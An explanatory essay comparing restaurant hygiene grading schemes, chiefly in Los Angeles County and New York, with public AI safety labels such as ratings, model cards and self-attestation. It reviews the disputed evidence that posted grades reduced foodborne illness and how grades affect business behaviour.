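# What restaurant grading schemes teach about public safety labels for AI systems

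## How does a restaurant grade work, and what are its counterparts for AI?

In a restaurant grading scheme, a food inspector visits the kitchen, counts the problems, and turns the count into a posted grade, which is a letter, number or symbol that the restaurant must display where customers can see it. Los Angeles, New York, Toronto and Denmark all use such schemes, and a few hundred American cities had one by the middle of the twentieth century.

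Similar labels are now appearing for artificial intelligence. A person who types a question into a chatbot cannot see how the company tested the model behind it, just as a diner cannot see the kitchen, so both need someone else to look and report back briefly. An AI safety label is any short public statement about the safety of an AI system or its developer, such as a rating, a mark or a certificate. Most of these labels are only a few years old, whereas restaurant grades have left decades of records on inspections, sales and illness. Researchers can use those records to study when a visible label changes what a business does and when it only reassures the public. There is not yet enough evidence from AI labels to settle that question.

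Lawyers and economists also tend to cite restaurant grades when they argue that simple public labels work. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) calls the grades the "poster child" of this idea, then criticises them at length.

### One grade in Los Angeles County

The grade starts with a written standard. California's legislators wrote the California Retail Food Code, which covers matters like how hot a restaurant must keep its soup and when cooks must wash their hands. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health enforces the code in almost all of the county, and its *Retail Food Inspection Guide for Permanent Food Facilities* (2025) explains the procedure to owners and inspectors.

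The department first sorts restaurants by risk, based on the food they serve, how they prepare it and how they have behaved in the past. High-risk restaurants get three routine inspections a year, moderate-risk ones get two and low-risk ones get one. A routine inspection is a full, unannounced visit that starts a new grading cycle. The inspector shows identification, asks the staff open-ended questions about how they work, takes temperatures and photographs, and marks each item on a long form as in compliance, out of compliance, not applicable or not observed. "Not observed" means that the kitchen normally does a task, such as cooling a pot of beans, but nobody was doing it during the visit, so the inspector could not judge it.

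Every restaurant starts an inspection with 100 points and loses some for each violation. Inspectors deduct one point for a low-risk violation. For a violation that could readily make somebody ill, they deduct two points if it is minor and four if it is major, meaning that it poses an imminent health hazard. Since 2016, they have also deducted an extra three points for two or more major violations in one visit, and an extra seven for a closure due to vermin, sewage or lack of water (Department of Public Health, *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System*, 2016).

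Here is how an inspector might score an imaginary restaurant, using violations from the Department of Public Health's older *Reference Guide for the Food Official Inspection Report*. A cook handles raw chicken and then picks up clean plates without washing (major, four points). Crates block the sink where staff wash their hands (minor, two points), and the refrigerator holds several portions of cooked food at 47°F, or about 8°C, which is slightly too warm (minor, two points). The restaurant has 92 points left. If the inspector also finds a pan of soup on the steam table at 120°F, far below the required temperature, that is a second major violation. The restaurant loses four points plus the three-point surcharge, and its score drops to 85. It doesn't regain any points if staff move the crates and throw out the soup while the inspector watches.

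The score is the inspector's point total, and a threshold is the score at which one grade changes to the next. Los Angeles sets its thresholds at 90, 80 and 70, so the soup lowers the imaginary restaurant's grade from an A to a B. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets no letter and must display its numerical score. The Department of Public Health's *Grading and Posting Requirements for Retail Food Facilities* defines an A as "generally superior" food handling and upkeep, a B as "generally good", a C as "generally acceptable", and anything lower as "poor".

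The inspector initials the card and posts it before leaving. It stays up until the next routine inspection, which for a low-risk business can be about a year later. Customers can ask to see the full report. The City of Alhambra (1998), one of the cities in the county, made it unlawful to remove the card or to run a food business without it posted.

A reinspection here means a later visit, often one the business expects, that can replace a poor grade. It is the owner's only way to change a grade early. In Los Angeles, the owner must request the visit within three business days and then pay a fee, and the inspector comes within ten days of the payment. The new score replaces the old one, and an owner can do this once in twelve months. The county itself uses "re-inspection" only for a follow-up visit that checks whether the restaurant has corrected its violations, which does not change the grade.

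The department can close restaurants as well as grade them. It can immediately suspend a restaurant's permit for an imminent health hazard, such as an infestation, a sewage backup, a lack of safe water or no way for staff to wash their hands. The inspector then posts a closure notice at the entrance stating the reason, and the restaurant stays shut until the department is satisfied that the owner has fixed the problem. A low score can also lead to closure, but the department's documents differ on how low and how often. The 2025 guide lists a single score under 70 as one of the grounds for suspension, while the page on posting requirements refers to two such scores within twelve months.

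A restaurant's letter grade sums up the whole inspection, but a single hazard can be enough to close the restaurant, whatever its grade. In August 2025, a ramen and sushi restaurant in Gardena scored 80, received a B, and had its permit suspended at the same inspection, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Retail Food Official Inspection Report* (2025).

Other places use the same parts with different symbols. New York starts at zero and adds demerit points. According to the NYC Health Department's *How We Score and Grade*, a restaurant with 13 points or fewer earns an A and one with 28 or more earns a C. Toronto posts a green, yellow or red notice, and its scheme won the Crumbine Award (2011), a prize for food protection. Denmark uses smiling, straight-mouthed and frowning faces. According to the Danish Veterinary and Food Agency's *Smiley symbols*, the face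 depends on the action the inspector took, from no remarks up to a fine or a police report.

### Where the letters came from

Letter grades for American restaurants came from milk grading. The US Public Health Service already graded milk in a model code, which is a text that federal officials write and that states and cities may adopt or ignore. In 1940 the Service proposed letter grades for restaurants too. As Ho recounts, this version did not use points. A restaurant earned an A by meeting all seventeen items on a list that ran from doors and windows to refrigeration. It got a B if it fell short only on a lesser item such as lighting or ventilation, and a C if it did worse. The code required restaurants to post the grade where customers could see it, and one official at the Service hoped this would make restaurants compete on sanitation.

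St. Louis, Atlanta, San Diego and Pittsburgh adopted restaurant grading, and by one estimate about 400 American cities had it in 1951. In 1962 the federal model code kept the letter grades but based them on demerit points.

In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by then responsible for the model code, dropped letter grades from it. Its officials had expressed doubts the year before, in a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. They accepted that publishing results would help customers choose and give owners a reason to improve. But they also thought that customers did not understand inspection results very well, and that a kitchen might change greatly after the inspector left, so a published result could give the customer "a false sense of security". The 1976 code kept a score out of 100, with 44 possible violations worth one to five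 points each. It let the public ask for the report but did not mention posting anything. In 1993 the FDA dropped the numerical score as well. It now wanted inspectors to concentrate on the steps in food preparation where contamination happens, and to spend less effort counting faults in floors, walls and ceilings.

Most cities abandoned their grades over these decades. San Diego, which had started in 1947, kept going.

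On November 16, 1997, a Los Angeles television station began a three-part series of hidden-camera film from restaurant kitchens, which led the county to bring back letter grades. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* describes how, after a public outcry, the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously one month later to require restaurants to post their grades, over the opposition of the state restaurant association. The rule was in force by January 16, 1998. The speed is less surprising because county inspectors were already scoring restaurants out of 100, so the new ordinance only had to convert the scores to letters and require restaurants to display them in their windows.

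Each city in the county could decide whether to join. The city of Los Angeles joined within months and Torrance waited until 2003, while seven small cities still have not adopted the rule, according to LAist's *LA County health grade colors have changed. Here’s what it all means*. Two economists later credited the cards with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, though others dispute this. New York's Board of Health cited that figure when it introduced letter grades in 2010.

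### Three counterparts for AI

An AI safety rating is a grade or score that an outside body gives to an AI system or its developer. Of the AI counterparts, it looks the most like a restaurant grade, and some ratings also use letters. A current example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute chose 37 indicators in six areas, including how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, standard test results and a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. The best overall grade was a C+. The experts have no right to enter the companies' offices, and the institute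 has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful.

Other raters grade products instead of companies. Common Sense Media (2023), an American advocacy group for children and families, began by scoring ten popular apps on a five-point scale against its own principles. Its founder, James Steyer, called for "a clear nutrition label for AI products", so people in the field already make the comparison with food.

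A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests, limits and risks. Longer ones, such as those Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, are often called system cards. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, sometimes with help from outside testers. Restaurants have an equivalent that customers never see. Los Angeles County gives owners a checklist so that they can inspect their own kitchens on the same form the inspectors use. Owners do not write the form, and their self-inspections do not produce a letter grade.

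Self-attestation is a developer's own declaration that it meets a standard, with no outside check before publication. One current example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which have many different uses, like the models behind chatbots. A company that signs the code declares that it will meet those duties by following the code. Signing is voluntary, though the Act is binding.

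In practice the three overlap. The Future of Life Institute uses model cards as evidence for its grades, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has signed the EU code. A safety test run by the developer can therefore appear in a model card and later count indirectly toward a rating.

| Label | Who writes the standard | Who measures | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
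| Restaurant grade (Los Angeles County) | State legislators write the code; the county sets the points | A county inspector, on an unannounced visit | Every customer at the door; anyone who asks can read the report | A poor card in the window, a follow-up visit, and closure if the hazard is serious |
| AI safety rating (*AI Safety Index*) | The rating body | Outside experts, working from public documents, test results and companies' answers | Anyone who looks up the index or reads press coverage of it | Bad publicity and a list of recommendations; the rater has no legal power |
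| Model card (Anthropic's system cards) | Mostly the developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Anyone who opens the document | Whatever the developer's own safety policy prescribes |
| Self-attestation (EU Code of Practice) | An outside body; for this code, experts whom the European Commission convened | The developer | Anyone who looks up which companies have signed | Nothing automatic; regulators can enforce the AI Act separately |

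## Did posted grades reduce foodborne illness?

The 20% fall that New York's Board of Health cited comes from a 2003 paper by Jin and Leslie, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. It compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles County with those in the rest of California, before and after the county introduced grade cards in January 1998. Nobody rechecked the result for nearly fifteen years. Three researchers then did, and found a fall of the same size in neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

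### How Jin and Leslie got to 20%

Jin and Leslie studied illness because they could not fully trust the inspection scores. Scores in Los Angeles rose sharply around the time the grade cards were introduced. Kitchens may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become more lenient because they knew a B would now drive customers away. Hospitalizations for foodborne illnesses such as salmonella are better evidence because they don't depend on inspectors' judgment.

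California's hospital data recorded the main diagnosis, month and approximate postal area of every admission in the state from 1995 to 1999. Jin and Leslie kept only the admissions for digestive disorders. With a medical researcher's help, they picked out the diagnoses that come from food in more than 90% of cases, and they used all the other digestive disorders, from ulcers to appendicitis, as a comparison group.

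The method builds on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place with a new policy to the change in places without it. Suppose a cool summer reduces food poisoning all over California. Los Angeles's figures would fall even without grade cards, but so would figures in the rest of the state, and subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of the weather. The comparison with other digestive illnesses accounts for general changes at Los Angeles hospitals, such as how readily they admitted people with stomach pains. Restaurant hygiene should not affect ulcers, so any change in ulcer admissions has some other cause and can be subtracted too.

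Here is the calculation with Jin and Leslie's own counts for the last year before the cards and the first year with them.

| Hospital admissions | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles County | 405 | 351 | −13.3% |
| Foodborne illness, rest of California | 634 | 654 | +3.2% |
| *Difference for foodborne illness* | | | *−16.5 points* |
| Other digestive illness, Los Angeles County | 59,585 | 61,305 | +2.9% |
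| Other digestive illness, rest of California | 139,645 | 145,261 | +4.0% |
| *Difference for other digestive illness* | | | *−1.1 points* |
| **Difference between the two differences** | | | **−15.4 points** |

The percentage change in foodborne admissions was 16.5 points better in Los Angeles than in the rest of the state, while the change in other digestive admissions was only 1.1 points better. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 15.4 points to attribute to the grade cards. Jin and Leslie called the yearly counts "basic and compelling evidence" that the cards had improved health.

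Jin and Leslie's full estimate comes from a regression on monthly hospital admissions in 57 postal areas. It also includes data from 1999, when foodborne admissions in Los Angeles fell by another 12%. Because cities in the county joined the scheme at different times, they could separate places where owners had to post the grade card from places where the county issued one but posting was voluntary. They reported a 20% fall with mandatory posting and a 13% fall with voluntary posting.

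Even a true fall of 20% would not prove that any kitchen got cleaner, since customers might have left dirty restaurants for clean ones. Jin and Leslie used restaurants' sales figures to estimate this switching and concluded that it could not account for the whole fall. The same calculation suggested that meals at home had also become safer, by about as much as restaurant meals. Jin and Leslie attributed this to supermarkets, which the county also inspects and grades.

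### A bad batch of eggs

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) grew out of plans for a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. The researchers initially accepted the reported 20% reduction and planned to measure hospital admissions. They then calculated that even an effect that large would be very hard to detect, so they wondered why it had been so visible in Los Angeles.

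Hospital admissions for food poisoning are a difficult measure to use because they are rare and come in bursts. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles County averaged 213 admissions a year for salmonella, against 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases. California's foodborne admissions for 1999, divided among 57 postal areas and twelve months, average 1.3 patients per area each month. With numbers this small, a single contaminated product can affect admissions more than anything restaurants do. In 2014, a salmonella outbreak linked to the poultry producer Foster Farms sickened 490 Californians and put 38% of them in hospital, which might be nearly a fifth of the state's foodborne admissions for a whole year.

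Records like these are poor, though better than any that exist for harm from AI systems. Ho and colleagues responded by collecting many more. They obtained hospital admissions for 1983 to 2009, cases from 1990 to 2015 of the illnesses that Californian doctors and laboratories must report by law, and salmonella cases going back to 1964. When they applied Jin and Leslie's model to only the five years it had originally covered, they got the same result. The longer series looked very different, because one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the early 1990s and was subsiding when the grade cards arrived.

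The outbreak came from eggs, and the major cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. In 1995 health officials in five Southern California counties, including Los Angeles, reported that illnesses from contaminated eggs had risen 700% to 1,782% in six years. Northern California had no overall increase. The five counties warned people about raw eggs, and egg producers, whose business was at risk, introduced salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995 and then fell for years. Jin and Leslie's data therefore begin near the top of the outbreak and end near the bottom, with January 1998 in between.

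Orange County, which borders Los Angeles, is the most useful comparison because it had a similar outbreak and has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

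In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles and by 40.8% in Orange County. Los Angeles had the bigger fall in 1999, but over the two years the rate fell more in Orange County, by about 46% compared with 41%. These figures come from raw counts of reported illness, so the pattern does not depend on a statistical model.

Eggs no longer carrying salmonella would also explain Jin and Leslie's odd result about meals at home. Eggs would become safer to eat both in restaurants and at home, which roughly matches Jin and Leslie's estimates.

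Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies the same analysis where no policy changed to see whether it still finds an effect. They took Jin and Leslie's model and pretended that the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. In fact, San Diego and Riverside had been grading for decades, and the rest did not grade at the time. With Ho and colleagues' version of the data, the model estimates a fall of about 27% for mandatory posting in Los Angeles and about 24% for the imaginary posting in the other counties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

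The cards may still have reduced illness, but the placebo test means that this method would have shown a large benefit in Los Angeles even if they hadn't.

### The missing term

Jin and Leslie's regression model also had a fault. The table of admissions above separates patients into four groups, by type of illness (foodborne or other digestive) and by place (Los Angeles or the rest of the state). The model allowed the two types of illness to follow separate paths in Los Angeles after 1998, but it forced them to follow the same path in the rest of the state because it lacked an interaction term that would have let them differ there.

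This matters because the two kinds of illness moved in opposite directions. In the other Southern California counties, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% after January 1998, while other digestive admissions rose by about 9%. A single path fitted to both shows a fall of about 5%. Compared with that path, Los Angeles seems to have done far better than its neighbours on foodborne illness and far worse on other digestive illness, although its actual changes were almost identical to theirs. The two errors combine into an apparent grading effect of about 24%. When Ho and colleagues put the missing term back, the effect disappears.

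The correction changes the estimate less when Los Angeles is compared with all the rest of California. The estimated effect of mandatory posting falls from about 27% to about 18% and is still statistically significant. It disappears only when Ho and colleagues also account for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its southern neighbours or by adding campylobacter, a common bacterium in poultry, so that salmonella no longer dominates the count.

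The choice of illnesses is open to argument. Jin and Leslie seem to have left out campylobacter because only about 80% of cases come from food, below their cut-off. Yet they included cysticercosis, a pork tapeworm infection that people in the United States mostly catch abroad and that can take years to cause symptoms. It made up more than 1,200 of the roughly 5,000 admissions they counted as foodborne. But some epidemiologists say that campylobacter rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. If so, including it could hide a real improvement by adding many cases that restaurants didn't influence. The comparison with Southern California avoids this problem because its result is the same with Jin and Leslie's original list of illnesses.

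The same problems affect a second Los Angeles paper, by Simon and colleagues (2005), whose co-authors included Jin, Leslie and county health department staff. They used data from 1993 to 2000, with appendicitis as the comparison illness, and estimated falls of 13% and 12%. In the online appendix to their re-analysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) note that the 2003 and 2005 papers share only 11 of 31 diagnosis codes, although both are presented as measuring foodborne illness. They reran the model that gave the 12% and again found a matching apparent effect in Southern California counties that had changed nothing. They could get close to the 13% only by excluding quarters in which a postal area had very few admissions. This suggests that Simon and colleagues may have dropped the places and months where nobody fell ill, which would bias the result.

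### Jin and Leslie's reply

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend a narrower form of their original conclusion. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California after 1998. The fall is pronounced compared with central and Northern California, but they agree that it is statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the Los Angeles rule also made food safer in the surrounding counties.

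*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), a response to the reply, quotes Jin and Leslie as also accepting that the estimates with the missing term are "more trustworthy". Adding that term roughly halves the reply's estimated effects. Both sides also agree that media attention and political pressure make it hard to isolate the cards' effect.

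Spillover is plausible. Orange County residents eat in Los Angeles, and a restaurant chain that retrains its cooks in one county may well do the same in the next. The timing also gives the idea some support, since Orange County's salmonella rate barely moved in 1997 and then fell sharply in 1998. A fading outbreak alone might have produced a smoother decline.

The objections are stronger, though. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as New York City is from Hartford, Connecticut. It is hard to see why cards in Los Angeles windows would do more for Orange County in 1998 than for Los Angeles. The speed of the supposed effect is another problem. Inspectors had more than 20,000 restaurants to visit, and by Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants had no grade card for about 85% of their combined days in the first quarter of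 1998. Yet Handan-Nader and Ho find that the effect appears in that same quarter, at the same size across the whole region. They also extend the data back by two years, to 1993, and find that Los Angeles and Northern California were already on different paths before the cards existed. That makes Northern California a bad comparison, and the surviving claim relies on it more than on any other.

Even if all these objections failed and the fall was due to something Los Angeles did in 1998, the grade cards might not have caused it. The television exposé led the county to make many changes at once, which the head of the health department called a "Marshall Plan for restaurant inspections". The ordinance that created the grades also required restaurant managers to get a food safety certificate. Inspectors began closing restaurants at three times the usual rate, and the department hired dozens more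 inspectors. As Ho and colleagues point out, comparing Los Angeles with other places can at best measure the combined effect of these changes.

### A randomised trial near Seattle

The trial that prompted the re-analysis went ahead, and it avoids most of these problems. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes how King County introduced its new restaurant ratings in stages, in random order, so that places still waiting for the ratings could be compared with places that already had them. An outbreak like the one in California would distort this comparison much less, because contaminated eggs would tend to reach both groups.

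The researchers counted reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions, and they designed the trial to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall. They found no evidence of any health benefit, according to Handan-Nader and Ho. This is the best-designed test so far, but it could easily have missed a fall of 5%. People also eat outside their own neighbourhoods, which would blur the contrast between places with and without ratings. A null result in one county, with its own kind of rating, also cannot rule out a benefit elsewhere.

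### New York

In his 2012 article, Ho used complaint calls and web searches about food poisoning to look for early signs that New York's 2010 letter grades had improved health. He found no clear improvement. Both measures are quick and cheap to collect, but they depend on what people think made them ill and whether they call or search. Posted grades might even prompt more complaints by reminding diners that kitchens can be dirty.

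Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, used a better measure. They compared laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases in the city and the rest of New York State each year from 1994 to 2015. Between 2010 and 2015, the rate fell from 15.9 to 10.7 cases per 100,000 people in the city and from 12.9 to 11.7 in the rest of the state. After allowing for earlier trends, they estimate that grading was associated with an extra fall of 5.3% a year in the city.

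This decline has a more believable shape than the one in Los Angeles. It happened gradually over several years, with no sudden drop when grading began, as one would expect if inspectors need time to reach every restaurant and owners need time to change their habits. From 2005 until letter grading began, the city scored inspections on points but posted no letter, and salmonella did not fall faster there than in the rest of the state. Firestone and Hedberg take this as a sign that public posting made the difference.

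But Firestone and Hedberg found that salmonella also fell in the counties around the city, which the city's grading rule does not cover. It fell by 7.5% a year there, against 8.8% in the city. They suggest spillover as an explanation, since about 550,000 people commute into Manhattan from outside the city and health officials record cases by where patients live rather than where they ate. This is more plausible than spillover across the whole of Southern California, because the distances are shorter and the number of commuters is known. However, a change in the region's food supply that made everyone safer would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know where the patients had eaten, and Firestone and Hedberg did not have that information.

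Firestone and Hedberg also acknowledge that New York changed its inspection frequency, fines and training when it introduced letter grades, so their study cannot show which of these changes helped. They describe their result as an association, not proof of cause.

### Comparing health agencies

*Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent* (Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg, 2024) builds on a 2020 survey of 140 local health agencies in the United States. In that survey, agencies that graded restaurants and published the results reported fewer outbreaks of foodborne illness than agencies that did neither.

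An agency can only report the outbreaks it detects, so a city with no system for handling complaints may look safer than one with better detection. Kim and colleagues therefore went back to the agencies, asked how they handled complaints, and compared the answers from 70 of them with federal outbreak records for 2016 to 2018. The concern was justified, since agencies that kept all their complaints in one central database reported twice as many outbreaks as those that did not.

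After adjusting for this, Kim and colleagues estimate that agencies with letter grades had 93% fewer outbreaks, while agencies with numerical scores had almost three times as many. Both numbers are doubtful. No other study of grading has found a reduction close to 93%, and the printed uncertainty range does not contain that estimate, probably because the lower limit is missing a zero. Los Angeles and New York assign letter grades by applying thresholds to numerical scores, so it would be strange if letter grades prevented outbreaks and numerical scores caused them.

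Kim and colleagues suggest that customers understand letters more easily than numbers. But if customers were driving the effect, posting results at the door should matter too, and it made no significant difference in this study. More likely, 70 agencies are too few to separate the effects of so many overlapping practices, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small. Fewer than one in five agencies answered the original survey, and just over half of those answered the follow-up. A cross-sectional study like this one also cannot show whether grades make a place safer or whether well-run health departments are more likely to adopt them.

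The inspections behind a grade may also fail to identify the restaurants that make people ill. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004), in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had the same average scores as restaurants without them. None of the twelve most often cited violations was a critical food safety hazard. Outbreaks are rare and many go unnoticed, so some restaurants with no recorded outbreak may have made people ill. Scores are also noisy, as New York's inspection records show. Still, if scores are poor predictors of outbreaks, steering customers towards higher scores cannot prevent many outbreaks. Any health benefit would have to come mostly from owners fixing the problems that cause illness.

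### How far the illness claim stands

Ho and colleagues searched the news for places that had considered publishing restaurant inspection results since 2003. They found 44, in seven countries, and somebody had cited the Los Angeles illness result in 61% of the debates. Nearly all the reports stated it as a certainty. One person who expressed doubt was the health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, who said of officials in Los Angeles, "They're not going to tell you it's a dud." CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers, still credits the county's programme with a 13.1% decrease in hospital admissions.

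That claim is only about illness. Jin and Leslie also found that scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Ho and colleagues did not re-test either finding and say they offer no evidence against them. Posted grades could change how owners and customers behave even if the effect on illness is too small to detect.

The 20% figure should be dropped, and a city that adopts posted grades today has no good reason to expect that large a fall in hospitalizations. Los Angeles did have fewer patients after 1998, but so did its neighbours, and the end of an egg-borne outbreak explains this much better than posted grades do. New York now provides the best evidence that grades help, but that evidence is suggestive at most, because the suburbs improved almost as fast as the city. A modest benefit is quite possible, and none of these studies could rule one out.

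## Why would a posted grade change what a business does?

If posted grades prevent any illness, they probably do it by giving owners a reason to spend time and money on cleaner kitchens. Customers may avoid a restaurant with a B in the window, and the manager may find the B humiliating. The city may fine the restaurant and send inspectors back more often. A review site or delivery app may show the grade to people who never walk past the window. There is fairly good evidence that customers react, but much less evidence that embarrassment matters.

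### Customers go elsewhere

Los Angeles is a useful place to study pressure from customers because the county had few other ways to influence restaurant owners. Jin and Leslie report in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* that the county did not fine restaurants for hygiene violations. Inspectors could close a restaurant only in extreme cases or after two consecutive scores below 60, and it usually reopened within days. An owner could score just above 60 year after year without any penalty.

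Jin and Leslie tested whether customers reacted to the grade cards by matching inspection records with confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors arrived at random times, so during 1998 some restaurants already had a card while others did not yet have one. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare the two groups in the same quarter, after allowing for each restaurant's usual revenue.

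Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score rose or fell. Once owners had to post the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in about $13,000 a year more than a B.

Most of the penalty comes from losing the A. Falling from a B to a C costs less than another 2% of revenue. A kitchen that improves its score from 91 to 99 gains nothing from the posted grade, because the letter stays the same. Customers therefore put the most pressure on owners whose scores are close to the threshold for an A.

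The gap between an A and a B is easier to believe than the overall gain of 5.7%. A restaurants may have drawn some of their extra customers from the comparison group, which was restaurants still waiting for a card. If so, part of the gain would disappear once every restaurant had a card. But the gap matters more to an owner deciding whether to clean up, because it measures how much a B would cost.

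Grades should matter most when customers know little about a business, and Jin and Leslie's work on restaurant chains supports this. Before restaurants posted grade cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independent restaurants in the same area. A customer who has a bad experience at one branch may avoid the others too, so a chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen. After restaurants began posting the cards, independents improved by 3.9 points more than chains did.

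Franchisees own their branches but use the chain's name, so they keep all the savings from cutting corners while every other branch shares the damage to the name. Before the grade cards, franchised branches scored about 0.6 points lower than branches the chain owned. At Burger King the gap was 4.89 points, and it shrank to 0.1 once each branch had its own card.

Twenty branches changed from company ownership to franchises before the cards were introduced. Their average score should have fallen by this reasoning, but it rose from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of any kind tend to make improvements at first. Twenty branches are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

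Customers can only punish a business for a bad grade if they know what the grade means. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, tested this with 1,149 Californians. San Francisco restaurants post a score out of 100 instead of a letter. Participants guessed how many restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

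People underestimated the danger at restaurants scoring 71 to 85 and overestimated it at those scoring 96 to 100. They also overestimated how well restaurants compared with their competitors, especially restaurants scoring 86 to 90. In early 2018, 59% of San Francisco's routine inspections ended with a score above 90, so a score of 88 was lower than most, even though it sounds like a good exam mark.

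Kim and Martin estimate that people would be willing to pay $2.87 less per meal, on average, if they understood the scores correctly. Their usual restaurant meal cost about $21. Showing people how many restaurants fell into each score range made the price they would pay more sensitive to the score, which would give owners a stronger reason to improve. But it closed less than a third of the $2.87 gap. People were also answering questions about imaginary scores, and they may behave differently when choosing a real restaurant.

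A good grade may also influence how people see the rest of the restaurant. *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* (Kang, 2015) compared grades in Manhattan with diners' ratings in the Zagat restaurant guide. Restaurants with an A had slightly higher ratings for food, service and especially decor, and they charged about 4% more. But the grades may not have caused these differences, since owners who look after the kitchen probably look after the dining room too.

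### A bad mark in the window

Managers may want an A even if no customer cares. Jin and Leslie suggest that owners' or managers' pride may have raised scores in Los Angeles. Their revenue results show that owners also had a financial reason to improve them, but do not rule out pride.

The evidence for pride is indirect. About a quarter of Los Angeles restaurants were already clean enough to earn an A before the cards existed, when they faced no fines or public grades. Jin and Leslie explain some of this by reputation, but some owners may have disliked running a dirty kitchen. Scores also rose by 3.25 points in cities where displaying the card was voluntary, compared with 4.40 points where it was mandatory. The voluntary cities improved even though a B or C had no detectable effect on revenue there.

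Neither fact is strong evidence. Owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a mandatory rule, which most of those cities soon adopted, and some of the rise in scores may have come from more lenient inspectors. A scheme designed to depend on embarrassment alone would be risky.

### Fines and extra visits

In New York, the grade affects a restaurant's inspections and fines as well as its reputation. According to *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015), inspectors visit a restaurant with an A once a year, one with a B twice a year and one with a C every four months. Fines ranged from $200 to $2,000 per violation, but from January 2011 a restaurant that earned an A at inspection paid none. An owner could therefore save money by getting an A even if every customer ignored the posted grade.

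Scores improved after New York began grading restaurants, though more slowly than the main estimate suggests. Meltzer and colleagues report that final scores, where lower is better, fell by about 4 points, or 17%, when grading began. But grading also changed which scores were final. Every inspection had counted before, whereas under grading a restaurant that missed an A was reinspected about a month later and only the second score counted. The owner had just received a list of faults to fix, so the second score would usually be better even if everyday standards stayed the same.

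Routine inspections are a stricter test. Scores on those visits worsened by 1.2 points at first, then improved by about a third of a point each quarter, so they took about a year to become better than before. The city health department's own study, which covered more than 43,400 restaurants between 2007 and 2013, found that the probability of scoring in the A range rose by 35% (reported in Krisberg, 2015).

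Many owners suspected that the grades were an excuse to collect more fines. Fines rose by about $65 per inspection at first, but the increase was gone by the second quarter after grading began, and fines kept falling. Meltzer and colleagues estimate that the programme cost the city about an extra $2.3 million a year in administration and labour.

The grades do not seem to have raised restaurant sales overall. In 2012 Mayor Michael Bloomberg credited them with a 9.3% increase, worth $800 million, but New York was recovering from a recession and other kinds of business were growing too. Meltzer and colleagues ran a placebo test that pretended grading had begun a year early, and found an even larger jump in sales at the false date. In the first year of grading, restaurants that already had a card did not earn significantly more than those still waiting for one.

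The published version of the study, *What Are the Financial Implications of Public Quality Disclosure?* (2019), added restaurants in bordering counties that did not grade restaurants. Meltzer and colleagues again found no effect on average revenue. Graded restaurants near those counties grew more slowly than those further away, which might mean that a few customers crossed the border. The average result does not depend on that explanation.

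An average of zero can hide large gains and losses. Silver, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants for 28 months and adjusted for how well each one complied with the food safety rules. Compared with a B, an A increased revenue and made closure less likely, while a C did the opposite. The simplest explanation for both studies' results is that grades moved customers between restaurants without making New Yorkers spend more on eating out, which still gives each owner a reason to want an A.

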